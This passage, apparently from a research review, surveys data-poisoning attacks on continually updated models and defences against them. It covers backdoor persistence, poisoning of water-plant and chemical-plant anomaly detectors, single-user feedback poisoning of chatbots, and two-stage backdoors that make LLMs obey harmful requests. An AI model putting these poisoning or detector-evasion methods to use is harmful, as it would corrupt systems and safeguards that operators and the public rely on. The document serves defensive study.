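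When Pawlak and colleagues raised the strength with which LwF preserves its old answers from 1 to 10, the loss on later tasks fell from 12.6 to 7.4 points, but the loss on earlier tasks rose from 3.1 to 7.1. A buffer of 2,000 clean images almost completely prevented both losses, as did training on all tasks at once. They point out that the buffer was certain to be clean only because the attacker could poison just one task. A slow attacker would already have had poisoned samples in it.

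The attacker also had to alter nearly all the images in the classes he chose, so the attack was far from slow. When he blurred only 80% of the images in half of the task's classes, the attack was much less effective.

#### Detecting a poisoned task

Pawlak and colleagues propose a detector based on task vectors, which describe how training on a task changes a model. The operator saves the weights before each task. After training, the operator runs the task's data through the old and new models and measures how far the average internal signals have moved in each layer. A running total of these distances across the layers rises more steeply for poisoned tasks, so the operator compares its slope, expressed as an angle, with a threshold. If the angle exceeds the threshold, the operator restores the saved weights and skips the task.

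To set the threshold, he trains several times on an early task that he assumes is clean and records the angle each time. With the largest of these angles as the threshold, the detector caught 80% of attacks that blurred all classes and 60% of those that blurred half. With the 90th percentile as the threshold, it caught 85% and 70%, and it wrongly flagged 2.2% of clean tasks in the test with half the classes blurred.

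That false-alarm rate matters more when attacks are rare. At these rates, if one task in a hundred were poisoned, about three quarters of the alarms would be false. The published percentages match a test with 45 clean and 20 poisoned tasks, although the paper gives the poisoned share as 8%. The detector judges each task separately, so an attacker who poisons 1% of every round would probably stay below the threshold.

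### Attacks on what a model has yet to learn

In *Catastrophic Learning*, Kluss and Bunzel (2026) tried to make a model fail at something it had not yet been taught. They call samples that do this "learning blockers". If an attack also makes the model forget what it already knows, they call the result "catastrophic learning".

Kluss and Bunzel ran about 4,500 simulations with three learners, which learned ten classes of images, one per iteration. The attacker altered the data of one iteration to lower accuracy on a victim class. Two of the learners, iCaRL and ER-ACE, use a replay buffer. The third, DER, adds a new part to the network in each iteration and freezes the old parts.

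Two of the six attacks need no access to the model:

- In label exchange, the attacker gives the current images the label of a future class, for example by labelling pictures of a 2 as 9.
- In tensor exchange, he keeps the current label but replaces the images with ones from the future class.

On handwritten digits, Kluss and Bunzel tested only iCaRL. Label exchange lowered its accuracy on the victim class for every pair of iterations they tried, by up to 62 points. Tensor exchange lowered it by 60 points when the attacker altered the first iteration and the victim class came in the last, nine iterations later.

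On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the victim class always came in the next iteration. Label exchange lowered DER's accuracy by up to 40 points. Tensor exchange hardly reduced DER's accuracy on the victim class, but it increased forgetting in all three learners by up to about 25 points.

The other four attacks use a copy of the model to compute small changes to the images. Two of them altered the victim class's own training images and brought accuracy on that class close to zero, but because they poisoned current data, they provide little evidence about effects on future learning. Results were mixed when the attacker altered images from the preceding iteration. One version slightly reduced ER-ACE's accuracy on the victim class in five of eight cases but raised it by over 20 points in another, and it improved iCaRL's accuracy in five of eight.

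Only the digit experiments tested whether an effect lasts, because in them several clean iterations could pass before the victim class arrived. They don't show whether the damage came from a lasting bias in the weights or from altered images that may have stayed in iCaRL's buffer and taken part in later updates. Both exchange attacks also altered the entire iteration, and the attacker had to know which class the model would learn later.

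### What longer experiments found

Some poison wears off quickly. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) put three well-known backdoors into the first of five image tasks, then trained the model on the other four using Learning without Forgetting (LwF), a continual-learning method. All three backdoors stopped working after two or three new tasks, as the model came to rely on the objects in the images instead of the trigger.

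Guo and colleagues then looked for parts of a network that change little. Over four further tasks, the weights of 200 neurons important to the first task changed by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.36 for randomly chosen neurons. Backdoors placed in such stable parts kept a high success rate with six learning methods. But to place them there, an attacker needs malicious code in the training software or control over the training of one task. An attacker who only sends samples can't choose which neurons will store their effect. Guo and colleagues also found that weights moved less from task to task under EWC than under a replay method (3.93 compared with 9.52 on their measure). This fits the earlier calculation that a penalty protecting old knowledge can also protect old poison.

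Experiments in federated learning ran for much longer after the attack:

- *BackFed* (2025) describes tests with 200 rounds of attack and 200 clean rounds. The backdoor's success rate stayed above 95% in a model that classifies the sentiment of short texts. In a language model, it fell by less than one point over the last 50 rounds.
- In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), the attackers left after 400 rounds. Two older backdoors then faded gradually, but the paper's own stayed effective for more than 1,000 rounds.
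- *DOPA* (2025) reports success rates close to 100% through 2,000 rounds under several defences, with a single malicious client. Under a stricter defence, the attack worked for up to 1,200 rounds.

These follow-ups are long enough to support a claim that the backdoors they tested persist. *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025) has a design that other studies could copy: 300 rounds of attack followed by 700 clean rounds, with measurements 100, 300 and 600 rounds after the attack ends. A single measurement can mislead, since the language-model backdoors of Souly and colleagues weakened under clean training, and which of them was stronger depended partly on when they were measured.

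Backdoors can also fade quickly at first and then very slowly. In *STAIN-FL* (2026), a backdoor's success rate was at least 50% in only 1 to 10 of the rounds after the attack, depending on the settings, but at least 25% in 272 to 387 of them. If the half-life were constant, the success rate would take slightly longer to fall from 50% to 40% than from 30% to 25%. Instead, it was between 40% and 50% for only 8 to 21 rounds, and between 25% and 30% for 136 to 225 rounds.

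This is the pattern to expect if clean data quickly correct the strongly curved directions and leave the flat ones almost unchanged. But an unpoisoned model that sometimes gives the attacker's answer would produce a similar tail, so the comparison should also include the success rate in a clean model.

None of these long experiments tracked a boundary that an attacker had slowly shifted in a region of ordinary inputs. Such a boundary should recover faster than a backdoor because ordinary traffic keeps supplying samples from the affected region, but this is uncertain for a detector that labels its own traffic.

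## How exposed are systems in use?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers gave the attacker access to the training data and ran the updates themselves. Someone attacking a system in use has to find his own way in. A slow attack needs four conditions:

- The attacker has a route into the training data that he can use many times, such as a sensor, an email account or a chatbot's feedback button.
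- He can influence the labels, either by supplying them or by sending inputs that the current model will label the way he wants.
- The operator updates the model often enough for the shifts to add up before ordinary changes in the data make the earlier poison useless.
- The operator's checks before each release are too weak to catch the shift.

The company's intrusion detector meets the first three conditions, since anyone can send it traffic, it labels that traffic itself, and it retrains every week. Outsiders can often see whether a service meets the first two, but they rarely know its update schedule or its release checks.

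### Poisoning a water plant's detector

Three related studies tested these conditions on industrial control systems, the networked computers that run physical processes such as water treatment. Sensors send level and flow readings to a controller, which opens valves and starts pumps. A detector checks the same readings for signs of an attack.

The detector in these studies is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a stretch of readings and then reconstructs it. It learns only from normal operation, so it reconstructs unusual readings badly. If $y_k$ stands for the readings at time $k$ and $\hat{y}_k$ for their reconstruction, the detector raises an alert when

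$$\min_{k}\,\lVert \hat{y}_k - y_k\rVert_\infty > \tau$$

The double bars denote the largest error across all sensors, and the minimum is over the last few time steps. The detector therefore raises an alert only if the largest error stays above the threshold $\tau$ for all of those steps, so a brief spike causes no false alarm. The operator regularly retrains the detector on recent readings that raised no alert.

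*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) gives the attacker control of a sensor. He might want to report a low water level while the tank is full, so that the controller keeps filling it until it overflows. The detector would flag the false level, so he first sends readings that move gradually toward it, much as the Boiling Frog attacker increased his chaff. He knows the detector's weights, training method and retraining schedule.

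Kravchik and Shabtai tried two ways of choosing the readings. In the simpler one, the attacker moves halfway from the normal signal to the planned false one. If that raises an alert, he tries a smaller step. If there is no alert, the readings enter the training data, the operator retrains, and the attacker continues from there. The other method runs the training backwards to calculate how each change in the readings would alter the weights, then takes many small steps.

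They tested both methods on ten attacks recorded at Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small-scale treatment plant in Singapore. Neither method could hide the attacks at full size, so they made the attacks smaller. On a scale where a sensor's normal readings run from 0 to 1, six attacks still failed at a size of 0.25. Four succeeded at sizes between 0.35 and 0.55, but the detector would have missed one of these even without poisoning. Halving the alert threshold stopped that one, and adding two related signals to the model stopped the other three.

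There are several reasons why this detector was hard to shift:

- Most of the planned readings lay far outside the range of the training data.
- Each reading appears in several overlapping stretches, so a false value has to fit what comes before and after it.
- The laws of physics link the sensors. If water flows into a tank, its level should rise, and an attacker who falsifies only the level breaks that link.
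- The network had few weights, so changing its response to false readings also spoiled its reconstruction of normal ones and caused false alarms.

Clean data probably exert a strong restoring pull here because they depend on the same weights that the attacker needs to move. The attacker also needed more poison as the training data grew. In one test on artificial signals, hiding even a moderate attack required more poisoned samples than there were clean ones.

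### What changed in 2021

In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021) reached almost the opposite result with the same type of detector and the same two methods. They tried to hide seven SWaT attacks from detectors that reconstructed 2, 10, 20 or 30 time steps at once. The simpler method succeeded in 25 of the 28 combinations of attack and window length and the other in 20, often with fewer than ten poisoned samples.

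The 2021 paper doesn't discuss the earlier result, but its set-up differed in ways that probably helped the attacker. The researchers simulated attacks by changing normal readings, never by more than the sensor's full normal range. In 2020, most of the recorded attacks exceeded that range, one by a factor of more than 20. Unlike in 2020, retraining in 2021 started from the already trained model and used the new poison with only the last part of the clean data.

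Against two of the attacks, the 2021 detector used the same four signals that had prevented poisoning in 2020, yet both attacks succeeded in almost every test. The number of signals therefore does not explain the difference, and the earlier advice to add more signals may depend on the rest of the set-up.

In the 2021 attacks on artificial signals, the attacker often needed several times as many poisoned samples as the original training set contained. With unlimited time, the attacker could make the detector accept almost any attack, but Kravchik and colleagues point out that the plant's normal changes would make old poison ineffective and that a human operator might notice a long campaign.

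They also found that lower alert thresholds and longer stretches of readings made poisoning harder. In a small test, combining two detectors worked even better. To hide an attack of size 0.5, the attacker needed 8 samples against a detector that looked at 2 time steps and 5 against one that looked at 22. Using both detectors raised the number to 62, because every sample had to get past both.

### When the plant reacts to the poison

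In both of these studies, the attacker altered recorded data, so later readings could not change in response. In a working plant, the controller also receives the false readings and acts on them. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) studied this feedback in the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant.

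One attack makes a flow sensor report too high a value for almost three hours. The controller closes a valve to compensate, and liquid builds up in the vessel behind it. When the attacker stops, the sensor reports the true, much lower flow. The controller opens the valve wide, the next vessel overfills, and the plant shuts itself down for safety.

Poisoned readings set off similar reactions on a smaller scale, which creates two problems for the attacker. First, the controllers change other signals that the detector also watches, and these changes can raise an alert even if the falsified signal looks normal. Second, each injection can bring the plant closer to a shutdown. In one test, an attack of the same size caused more shutdowns after four injections than after none. The attacker has to let the plant recover between injections, or they may cause a shutdown before the poisoning has shifted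 the detector enough to miss the attack.

The researchers solved both problems with two more models. One predicted how the other signals would respond to the poison. The second predicted whether the plant would shut down, and the attacker typically injected poison only if the predicted probability of a shutdown was below 40%. With these models, all four attacks they designed succeeded after 4 to 11 poisoned samples. The detector raised no alerts in three of the attacks. In the fourth, it raised alerts only just before the shutdown, too late for the operator to use them.

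To succeed, the attacker first had to collect data from many simulated attacks, with up to 19,537 test cases for a single shutdown predictor. Causing that many disturbances in a real plant would attract attention, so a real attacker would need an accurate simulator of the plant.

The attacker would also need to know what kind of detector the plant uses. When Kravchik and colleagues designed poison for an autoencoder and tested it on a convolutional network, another common type, it did not hide the attack in any of the 70 configurations. The poison reduced the second detector's error by a similar amount, but not below the alert threshold. The researchers defend their assumption that the attacker has full knowledge by noting that state-sponsored groups often attack such plants. These detectors look considerably safer against a less capable attacker.

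### Attempts on live services

Spam filters are easier to reach. Anyone can open an email account, send messages to it and mark them as legitimate, so an attacker can supply both the samples and the labels. Filters also have to update often because spam keeps changing. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless, though they tested this in experiments and not on a live service.

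*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) gives a first-hand account of attempts to poison classifiers at Google, where Bursztein led the anti-abuse research team. It lists data poisoning as one of three broad types of attack on classifiers. The most common form of poisoning the team observed was "model skewing", in which the attacker tries to pollute the training data. The reported examples include campaigns around 2017 and 2018 to skew Gmail's spam filter.

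The campaigns show that spammers thought poisoning was worth trying against one of the world's largest email services, but not that it worked. Outsiders can't judge that without knowing what share of the training labels the spammers controlled, how often Google updated the filter, and how much more spam got through after each campaign, and none of these figures appear to be public. It is also unclear whether any of the campaigns was slow. Google would have found it easier to recognise many false reports at once than a few each week.

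Microsoft's chatbot Tay is often cited as an example of poisoning by users. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within about a day, after users had got it to post racist and other offensive messages. The poisoning was fast and public, and its effects were obvious, so the case provides little evidence about slow attacks meant to go unnoticed.

### One user's votes

Many chatbots have a feedback button, and their developers often use the votes as training data. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single user could teach a language model something false through these votes.

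The user can't write the model's answers, so he asks the model to toss a coin and reply with one of two statements. In one example, the statements are that a "wag" is an African jungle animal and that no such species exists. He gives a thumbs-up whenever the model picks the false statement. The coin toss makes both answers about equally likely, which matters because he can't reward a false answer that the model never gives, and rewarding one that it always gives would change little.

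The main tests used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model. The training set had 2,000 items, 200 from the attacker and the rest from a public collection of ordinary feedback. Zephyr gave the false answer in 68% of attempts, so by this report's calculation a user would need about 290 attempts to collect 200 false answers. The table shows how often the trained model gave the attacker's answer when nobody mentioned a coin.

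| What the user taught | Choice between two answers | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| An invented creature | 51% to 65%, up from 5% | Little effect |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | Little effect |
| Insecure program code | 53% | 60% |

The result for the invented creature was 65% when the coin-toss prompt also contained the question "What is a Wag?". The model's score on a general knowledge test stayed about the same, so an operator who checked only that score would have noticed nothing.

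The results of the two-answer tests look stronger than they are, because a model that guessed would score 50%. At 51%, Zephyr had lost its preference for the truth but had not adopted the falsehood. The attack on facts mostly failed on open questions, which are closer to normal use, even when 2,000 of 5,000 training items were poisoned. With 5,000 of 10,000 items poisoned, the model gave the false answer 16% of the time. The code result is more worrying, because the user taught the model to switch off a security check when fetching data from a website, and it did so in 60% of its open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than believe something new.

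The number of poisoned items mattered more than their share, as it did in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. With 100 poisoned items about false news and 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suspect that ordinary feedback hardly counteracts the poison, the same explanation given earlier for backdoors.

The attack succeeded far less often with DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, than with KTO, which learns from individual up and down votes and was used in the main tests. With DPO, the attack produced the false answer in 11% of two-answer questions and 5% of open ones. The paper nevertheless calls the two methods' results comparable.

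The set-up resembles a commercial service in one important way, because the attacker needs only prompts and votes, but it was otherwise easier to attack. The researchers simulated the feedback, used small open models and added no filter. A company could limit how many votes it uses from each account or discard hundreds of similar prompts about coin tosses, though a determined user could open more accounts. The researchers also trained each model only once, so the experiment doesn't show whether ten votes in each of twenty updates would have the same effect as 200 votes in one, which is the main question for slow poisoning.

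### Poison in two training stages

Developers usually train a chatbot in several stages, and each can use data from a different source. After initial training on large amounts of text, supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate example answers, and preference training then teaches it which answers people like better. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned both of these later stages with the same backdoor, a phrase that makes the model obey harmful requests it would normally refuse.

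Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%) in the first stage gave the backdoor a success rate of over 90%. Clean preference training then reduced the rate to nearly zero. A developer who tested the model at that point would have thought the backdoor was gone. But the backdoor could return if the preference data also contained poison.

The training method determined whether the attacker needed to poison both stages. PPO trains a separate model to score answers, then trains the chatbot to earn high scores. Under PPO, the first-stage backdoor alone faded, and poisoning 5% of the preference data without it had almost no effect. Poisoning both stages worked in the larger models but not in the smallest, which had 1.7 billion parameters.

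With DPO, the attacker could skip the first stage. Poisoning 1.5% of the preference data gave a success rate of 92.8% on the smallest model, and poisoning 2% gave 100%. Poisoning 0.5% of the data in the first stage and 1% in the second also gave 100%. Sanderson and colleagues describe this split as a better use of the same total budget, but the two stages use datasets of different kinds and sizes, so equal percentages don't mean equal numbers of samples.

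When the researchers inserted clean DPO training between the first stage and the poisoned PPO training, the first-stage backdoor became too weak for the later poison to revive.

These experiments concern a backdoor with a fixed trigger, not a boundary that shifts slightly each round. But like the quiet phase in Pang and colleagues' attack, they show that a model can pass a test while earlier poison still has some effect on its weights. An operator who checks each update separately could therefore underestimate their combined effect.

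### Why so few cases are public

There is very little public evidence of slow poisoning against deployed systems. The Gmail campaigns were real attempts, but their effect is unknown. There seems to be no documented case where an attacker shifted a deployed classifier's decision boundary over many updates and someone measured the shift.

Attackers may rarely try slow poisoning. Someone who wants to get one spam message or one data transfer past a classifier can often use evasion, which is much faster than months of poisoning. The industrial studies also suggest that a slow attack can require detailed knowledge of the target, and an unexpected update could undo the attacker's work.

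But the lack of known cases could also mean that victims don't notice attacks or don't report them. Operators can easily mistake the effects of a successful attack for concept drift. To tell the two apart, they would need old versions of the model and a record of where each training sample came from. Operators who find an attack also have reasons not to report it, since publishing the details could embarrass them and help other attackers.

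The lack of public reports of slow attacks is weak evidence that they are rare. If only one attack in a hundred became public, the chance of hearing about none of 100 attacks would be $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If half became public, the chance of hearing about none of ten would be only about 0.1%. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, so we can't tell from the lack of reports whether slow attacks are rarely used or rarely detected.

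## Can sample filters and drift detectors catch a slow attack?

Operators can look for poison with a filter, which checks each sample before an update and discards suspicious ones, or with a drift detector, which monitors the stream or the model and raises an alarm when it changes. Both compare new data with a baseline, and a slow attacker tries to make each comparison look normal. Whether a check detects the attack depends largely on how far back its comparison goes.

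### Adding up the shifts

Take the version of the invented detector in which nothing pulls the centre $m$ back, so the attacker moves it by 0.015 in every round. Suppose random disturbances also move it in every round, independently and with a standard deviation of 0.05. (The figures in this part and the next are an original calculation.)

The attacker shifts the centre by only 0.3 standard deviations per round. Suppose the operator raises an alarm whenever the centre rises by more than 3 standard deviations in one round. Without an attack, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 rounds is 13%. With the attack, the chance of at least one alarm rises only to 29%, so an alarm is only weak evidence of an attack.

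The total shift is more informative. If the attacker moves the centre by $u$ per round and the disturbances have standard deviation $s$, then after $T$ rounds the attack's share of the total, in standard deviations, is

$$\frac{uT}{s\sqrt{T}} = \frac{u}{s}\sqrt{T}$$

After 100 rounds, the attacker has moved the centre by 1.5, which is 3 times the random part's standard deviation of 0.5. An operator who tests the total at that point, again with a limit of 3 standard deviations, has a 50% chance of finding the attack and a 0.13% chance of a false alarm. Testing the total after every round could find the attack sooner, but it also raises the chance of a false alarm.

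By round 100, however, this detector already misses 31% of attacks. A slower attacker does even more damage before the cumulative check catches him. If he halves his push to 0.0075, the total takes 400 rounds to reach the limit of 3 standard deviations. By then the centre is at 3.0 and the detector misses 84% of attacks.

If the 0.05 noise is only an error in measuring the centre, it doesn't build up from round to round. A detector that compares the current centre with the original one then catches about 96% of attacks after about 15 rounds. If clean data pull the centre back, the shift stops at 0.16, which does little harm but never stands out from accumulated random movement.

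### When the baseline moves too

A check that covers many rounds can still miss the attack if its baseline moves with the model. Suppose the operator compares the centre with its average over the previous eight rounds. The attacker has poisoned those rounds too, so the average rises as fast as the centre and always trails it by 4.5 rounds of poison, or 0.0675. That gap stays at about 0.76 standard deviations of the random part, however long the attack lasts.

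Of the detectors described earlier, the face-template detector compares the directions of successive updates. The task-vector detector measures each task separately, so it has the same weakness as a single-round check.

Some standard drift detectors do accumulate evidence. Korycki and Krawczyk describe two of them. The Page-Hinkley test adds up the differences between current accuracy and average accuracy over a window of older samples. ADWIN compares the averages of an older and a newer window and adjusts the window sizes to the stream. But both need a trustworthy quantity to monitor. If the company's detector labels its own traffic, its predictions always match the labels, so its measured accuracy stays perfect while the boundary moves.

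Keeping the baseline fixed solves this problem, but the total grows in the same way if the company's traffic really changes by 0.015 a round. A cumulative check can therefore show that the model has moved a long way, but not whether an attacker moved it.

### Filters that judge one sample at a time

Sample filters don't track the combined effect of the injected samples, so they can only stop a slow attack by excluding the kind of sample it needs. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, by Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, determines when four common filters do this. It assumes a logistic regression learner that updates after every sample and an attacker who knows the filter and its settings.

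The argument depends on what one update does to the weights. With the logistic loss and labels $y$ of +1 or −1,

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\,\frac{y_t x_t}{1+e^{\,y_t w_t^{\top}x_t}}$$

The fraction is always a positive multiple of $y_t x_t$, so each sample pushes the weights in that direction. The filter determines which directions are available. If no combination of permitted pushes leads from the initial weights to the attacker's target, he cannot reach it with any number of samples. If he can push straight towards the target with samples of any small size, he needs about $C\log(\lambda/\epsilon)$ samples to come within a distance $\epsilon$ of a target model with weights of length $\lambda$, where $C$ is a constant that depends on the filter and the learning rate. Coming ten times closer then takes only a fixed number of extra samples.

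For example, suppose a classifier has one feature, with class +1 centred at $x=2$ and class -1 at $x=-2$, and the attacker wants to turn its weight from positive to negative. If the filter accepts only samples within 1 of their class centre, $yx$ always lies between 1 and 3, so every update raises the weight. If the filter accepts samples within 2.5, the attacker can submit $x=-0.5$ with the label +1, which lowers the weight.

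The table gives the conditions for the four filters. The last two use class centres computed from clean data that the attacker can't change.

| Filter | What it accepts | Rapid poisoning possible | Poisoning impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm limit | Inputs up to a set length | Always | Never |
| Labelling oracle | Inputs up to a set length, with labels from an annotator | If small permitted samples push straight towards the target | If all permitted pushes lie in a convex region with no point in the target's direction |
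| Distance to centroid | Samples close to their class centre | If the limit exceeds either centre's distance from the origin | If both class centres push away from the target and the limit is small enough |
| Slab | Samples close to their class centre along the line between the two centres | If either class's permitted strip contains the origin | If all permitted pushes go one way along that line and the target lies the other way |

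Between these conditions, a stricter norm limit slows poisoning, because $C$ grows as the permitted length shrinks, but the limit also discards more clean samples.

The impossibility results matter less for a slow attack than they seem to. In the experiments, the attacker wanted to reverse the model completely, with $w^*=-\tilde w$, where $\tilde w$ are the weights learned from clean data. An attacker who wants only a modest shift has a target close to $\tilde w$, and clean samples already push the weights in roughly that direction, so a filter that lets the model learn from clean data will often leave the target within reach.

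The slab filter also ignores some directions. In the example of the old network protocol that nobody uses, both class centres are 0 for that feature, so it doesn't affect the slab score. The attacker's connections can therefore pass the filter if they look ordinary in other respects. The theory also assumes that the labelling oracle follows a fixed rule, but in a self-labelling detector the rule moves with the boundary.

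### Easy and hard learning tasks

Clean samples that arrive between poisoned ones can undo the poison's effect, to a degree that depends on how easy the task is. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri proved this for two artificial tasks in which the attacker could add one poisoned sample for every ten clean ones and the learner's only defense was a norm limit of 1.

In the easy task, the input is 1 or −1 and the label is its sign. Any one clean sample gives the learner all the information it needs, and the attacker can't cause errors on more than 10% of clean samples. In the hard task, each clean sample has 10,000 features, only one of which is non-zero. The attacker can cause errors on at least half of the first million clean samples with probability above 99%.

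The attacker wins the hard task because he can poison all the features together. With a learning rate of 1, a clean sample moves one of the 10,000 weights by at most 1, or 0.0001 per weight on average. A poisoned sample of length 1 can move every weight by up to 0.01. With one poisoned sample for every ten clean ones, that is up to 0.001 per weight for each clean sample, ten times the clean push. (This comparison is an original calculation.)

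Results on real data were similar. Breast-cancer records with nine features were the easiest to protect, and film reviews with 100 features were the hardest. When 10% of the stream was poisoned and the filter was weak, the learner made more mistakes on the reviews than there were poisoned samples. Two image collections with 784 features were in between, perhaps because their images are similar in size and position. The slab filter did best on all four datasets. The distance-to-centroid filter worked better than the norm limit on every dataset except the film reviews. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri left out the labelling oracle because they had no suitable labelling rule for the real data.

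The learner usually made the fewest mistakes when the filter discarded 10% or 30% of the clean samples, which is a substantial loss. The streams had at most 1,000 samples and no planned concept drift. In a real network, a filter with fixed class centres would probably discard more clean samples as the traffic changed, but recomputing the centres from recent data would let the attacker shift them gradually.

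### Rejecting surprises and running two learners

The filter by Collinge and colleagues uses the current model as its baseline and rejects samples whose labels have low probability under that model. In their test on handwritten digits, it stopped the attack without worsening performance at other times, but they don't report how many clean samples it rejected. An attacker whose samples stay just inside the boundary, as in chronic poisoning, would pass this filter every round, because the current model already gives those samples the label the attacker wants.

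Their second defence runs two classifiers side by side, one with a learning rate of 0.1 and one with a rate of 0.0001. The combined output is

$$f = \lambda f_{\text{fast}} + (1-\lambda) f_{\text{slow}}$$

and the system adjusts $\lambda$ to minimise the error on a validation set, which in the experiment consisted of 200 clean samples. Before the attack, the fast classifier had a weight of 0.92, the largest value allowed. When the attacker began to poison 17% of the samples, the weight gradually fell to 0.08, so the slow classifier took over and the total error rose less. After the attack, the fast classifier recovered and got its weight back.

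Like slow learning in general, this defence works better against a burst than against a patient attacker, who can move both classifiers. If nothing pulls them back, the slow classifier will shift just as far after about 1,000 times as many updates. The defence also depends on the validation set. If the set contains no traffic of the kind the attacker wants accepted, nothing will prompt a change in $\lambda$. If the set is old, the slow classifier may score better on it even after a genuine change in the traffic, which would delay adaptation. Collinge and colleagues also suggest validating on a rolling window of recent training samples, but the attacker could poison that too. They tested neither defence against an attacker who knew about it.

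### Separating real drift from poisoned drift

Korycki and Krawczyk tried to build a drift detector that follows real changes and ignores false ones. They assume that real drift grows more prominent in the stream, while attacks come and go and usually make up a small part of the data.

Their detector is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that compresses each sample and its label and then reconstructs them. It learns from the stream in batches of 25 to 100 samples and works as follows:

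1. It measures the distance between each sample and its reconstruction and averages this error over the batch. Data unlike what it has learned produce larger errors.
2. It fits a straight line to the errors of recent batches to find their trend.
3. It applies a Granger causality test, which asks whether one series helps to predict another, to the trends of successive batches. If the old trend no longer helps to predict the new one, it signals drift.

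Two additions limit how much poison affects the network's own training. One reduces the effect of extreme samples on each update. The other models noise in every input feature and switches off features that look corrupted.

The tests covered twelve streams of 1 million to 9.6 million samples. For instance-level poisoning, Korycki and Krawczyk gave wrong labels to a randomly chosen 5% to 25% of samples. For concept-level poisoning, they inserted 10 to 100 false patterns of 250 samples each. The table shows the results for two security streams and the range over all twelve, next to the range for five standard drift detectors.

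| Stream | Instance-level: robust detector | Instance-level: standard detectors | Concept-level: robust detector | Concept-level: standard detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network intrusions (KDD) | 0.83 | 0.60–0.69 | 0.76 | 0.35–0.47 |
| Botnet attacks on connected devices | 0.95 | 0.73–0.87 | 0.90 | 0.63–0.74 |
| All twelve streams | 0.69–0.95 | 0.40–0.87 | 0.60–0.90 | 0.17–0.74 |

These scores are hard to interpret. Korycki and Krawczyk define the measure as the relative loss of accuracy under attack, so a lower score should be better, yet they treat higher scores as better throughout. The scores may instead show the share of accuracy that remained. Either way, the accuracy curves support the ranking.

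The false patterns did severe damage, although even 100 of them contain only 25,000 samples, at most 2.5% of any stream. With the standard detectors, the classifier ended up worse than random guessing, apparently because it kept adapting to the false patterns. Of the new detector's two additions, limiting extreme samples helped more against single wrong labels, and modelling noise helped more against false patterns. Without either addition, the new detector did only slightly better than the standard ones.

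A slow attack can keep the share of poisoned samples the same for months, with all of them pushing the same way, whereas the detector was designed for poisoning that comes and goes. The detector looks for a break between successive trends in the error, so it may miss a small, steady rise that is easy to predict from the rise before it. The network also keeps learning from the stream, so its baseline moves. Tests with randomly mislabelled samples don't cover these problems. Korycki and Krawczyk didn't report how often the detector raised false alarms, since they judged it by the classifier's accuracy, and they didn't test an attacker who knew how the detector worked.

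### Comparing a model with its earlier self

An operator who keeps old versions of a model can ask how differently they treat the same sample. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, used this idea against the attack by Pang and colleagues, in which a quiet phase prepares the model for a sudden collapse. For a sample $x$, they define the Memorization Discrepancy as

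$$D\big(f(x;\theta_{t-k}),\,f(x;\theta_t)\big)$$

where $f$ gives the class probabilities, $\theta_t$ are the current weights and $\theta_{t-k}$ those from $k$ epochs earlier. In most experiments, $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they differ. If the earlier model gave two classes 60% and 40% and the current one gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.31.

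The attacker designs images for the current model without considering earlier versions. So Zhu and colleagues expected the current model and an earlier version to disagree more about these images than about clean ones, especially if the earlier version was much older. The table shows average discrepancies for clean and poisoned CIFAR-10 images.

| Network | 4 epochs back: clean / poison | 20 epochs: clean / poison | 28 epochs: clean / poison | 36 epochs: clean / poison |
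|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.43 / 0.73 | 0.47 / 1.58 | 0.73 / 4.02 | 2.46 / 4.10 |
| VGG-11 | 0.52 / 0.33 | 0.95 / 0.89 | 1.98 / 3.65 | 5.70 / 14.54 |
| Small network | 0.43 / 1.04 | 0.46 / 1.91 | 1.05 / 3.74 | 1.89 / 5.80 |

An older baseline usually helped, but the best age depended on the network. For VGG-11, the poisoned images had a lower discrepancy than the clean ones at 4 and 20 epochs, so a comparison with a recent version would have made the clean images look more suspicious. For ResNet, the ratio was much larger at 28 epochs than at 36.

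The defence built on this measure corrects suspicious images instead of discarding them. If an image's discrepancy exceeds a threshold, the defence changes the image in small steps that lower the model's loss, until the discrepancy falls below the threshold or a set number of steps is reached. The next table gives accuracy after clean training and after the attack's final batch for this defence, no defence, gradient clipping (which limits the size of each update) and correcting every image.

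| Defence | CIFAR-10: clean / attack | CIFAR-100: clean / attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% / 50.4% | 55.8% / 32.6% |
| Gradient clipping | 86.2% / 75.1% | 60.2% / 43.8% |
| Correct every image | 77.2% / 75.3% | 49.5% / 44.4% |
| Correct only suspicious images | 84.7% / 77.3% | 55.0% / 45.4% |

Correcting only suspicious images gave the best accuracy under attack, but it beat plain clipping by only about 2 points and was less accurate than clipping on clean data. On CIFAR-10, it also took about 13 times as long per batch as clipping.

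Lowering the threshold from a high setting to a low one cut the share of the attacker's examples that passed the check from 87.5% to 12.5%, but it also reduced accuracy from 87.1% to 80.8%. False alarms were common. At the settings used in the main tests, entirely clean data met the condition for correcting an image 28% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 24% on CIFAR-100. The threshold also has to match the age of the earlier model. When Zhu and colleagues replaced that model with a newer one without adjusting the threshold, accuracy after the attack fell from 77.3% to 63.6%.

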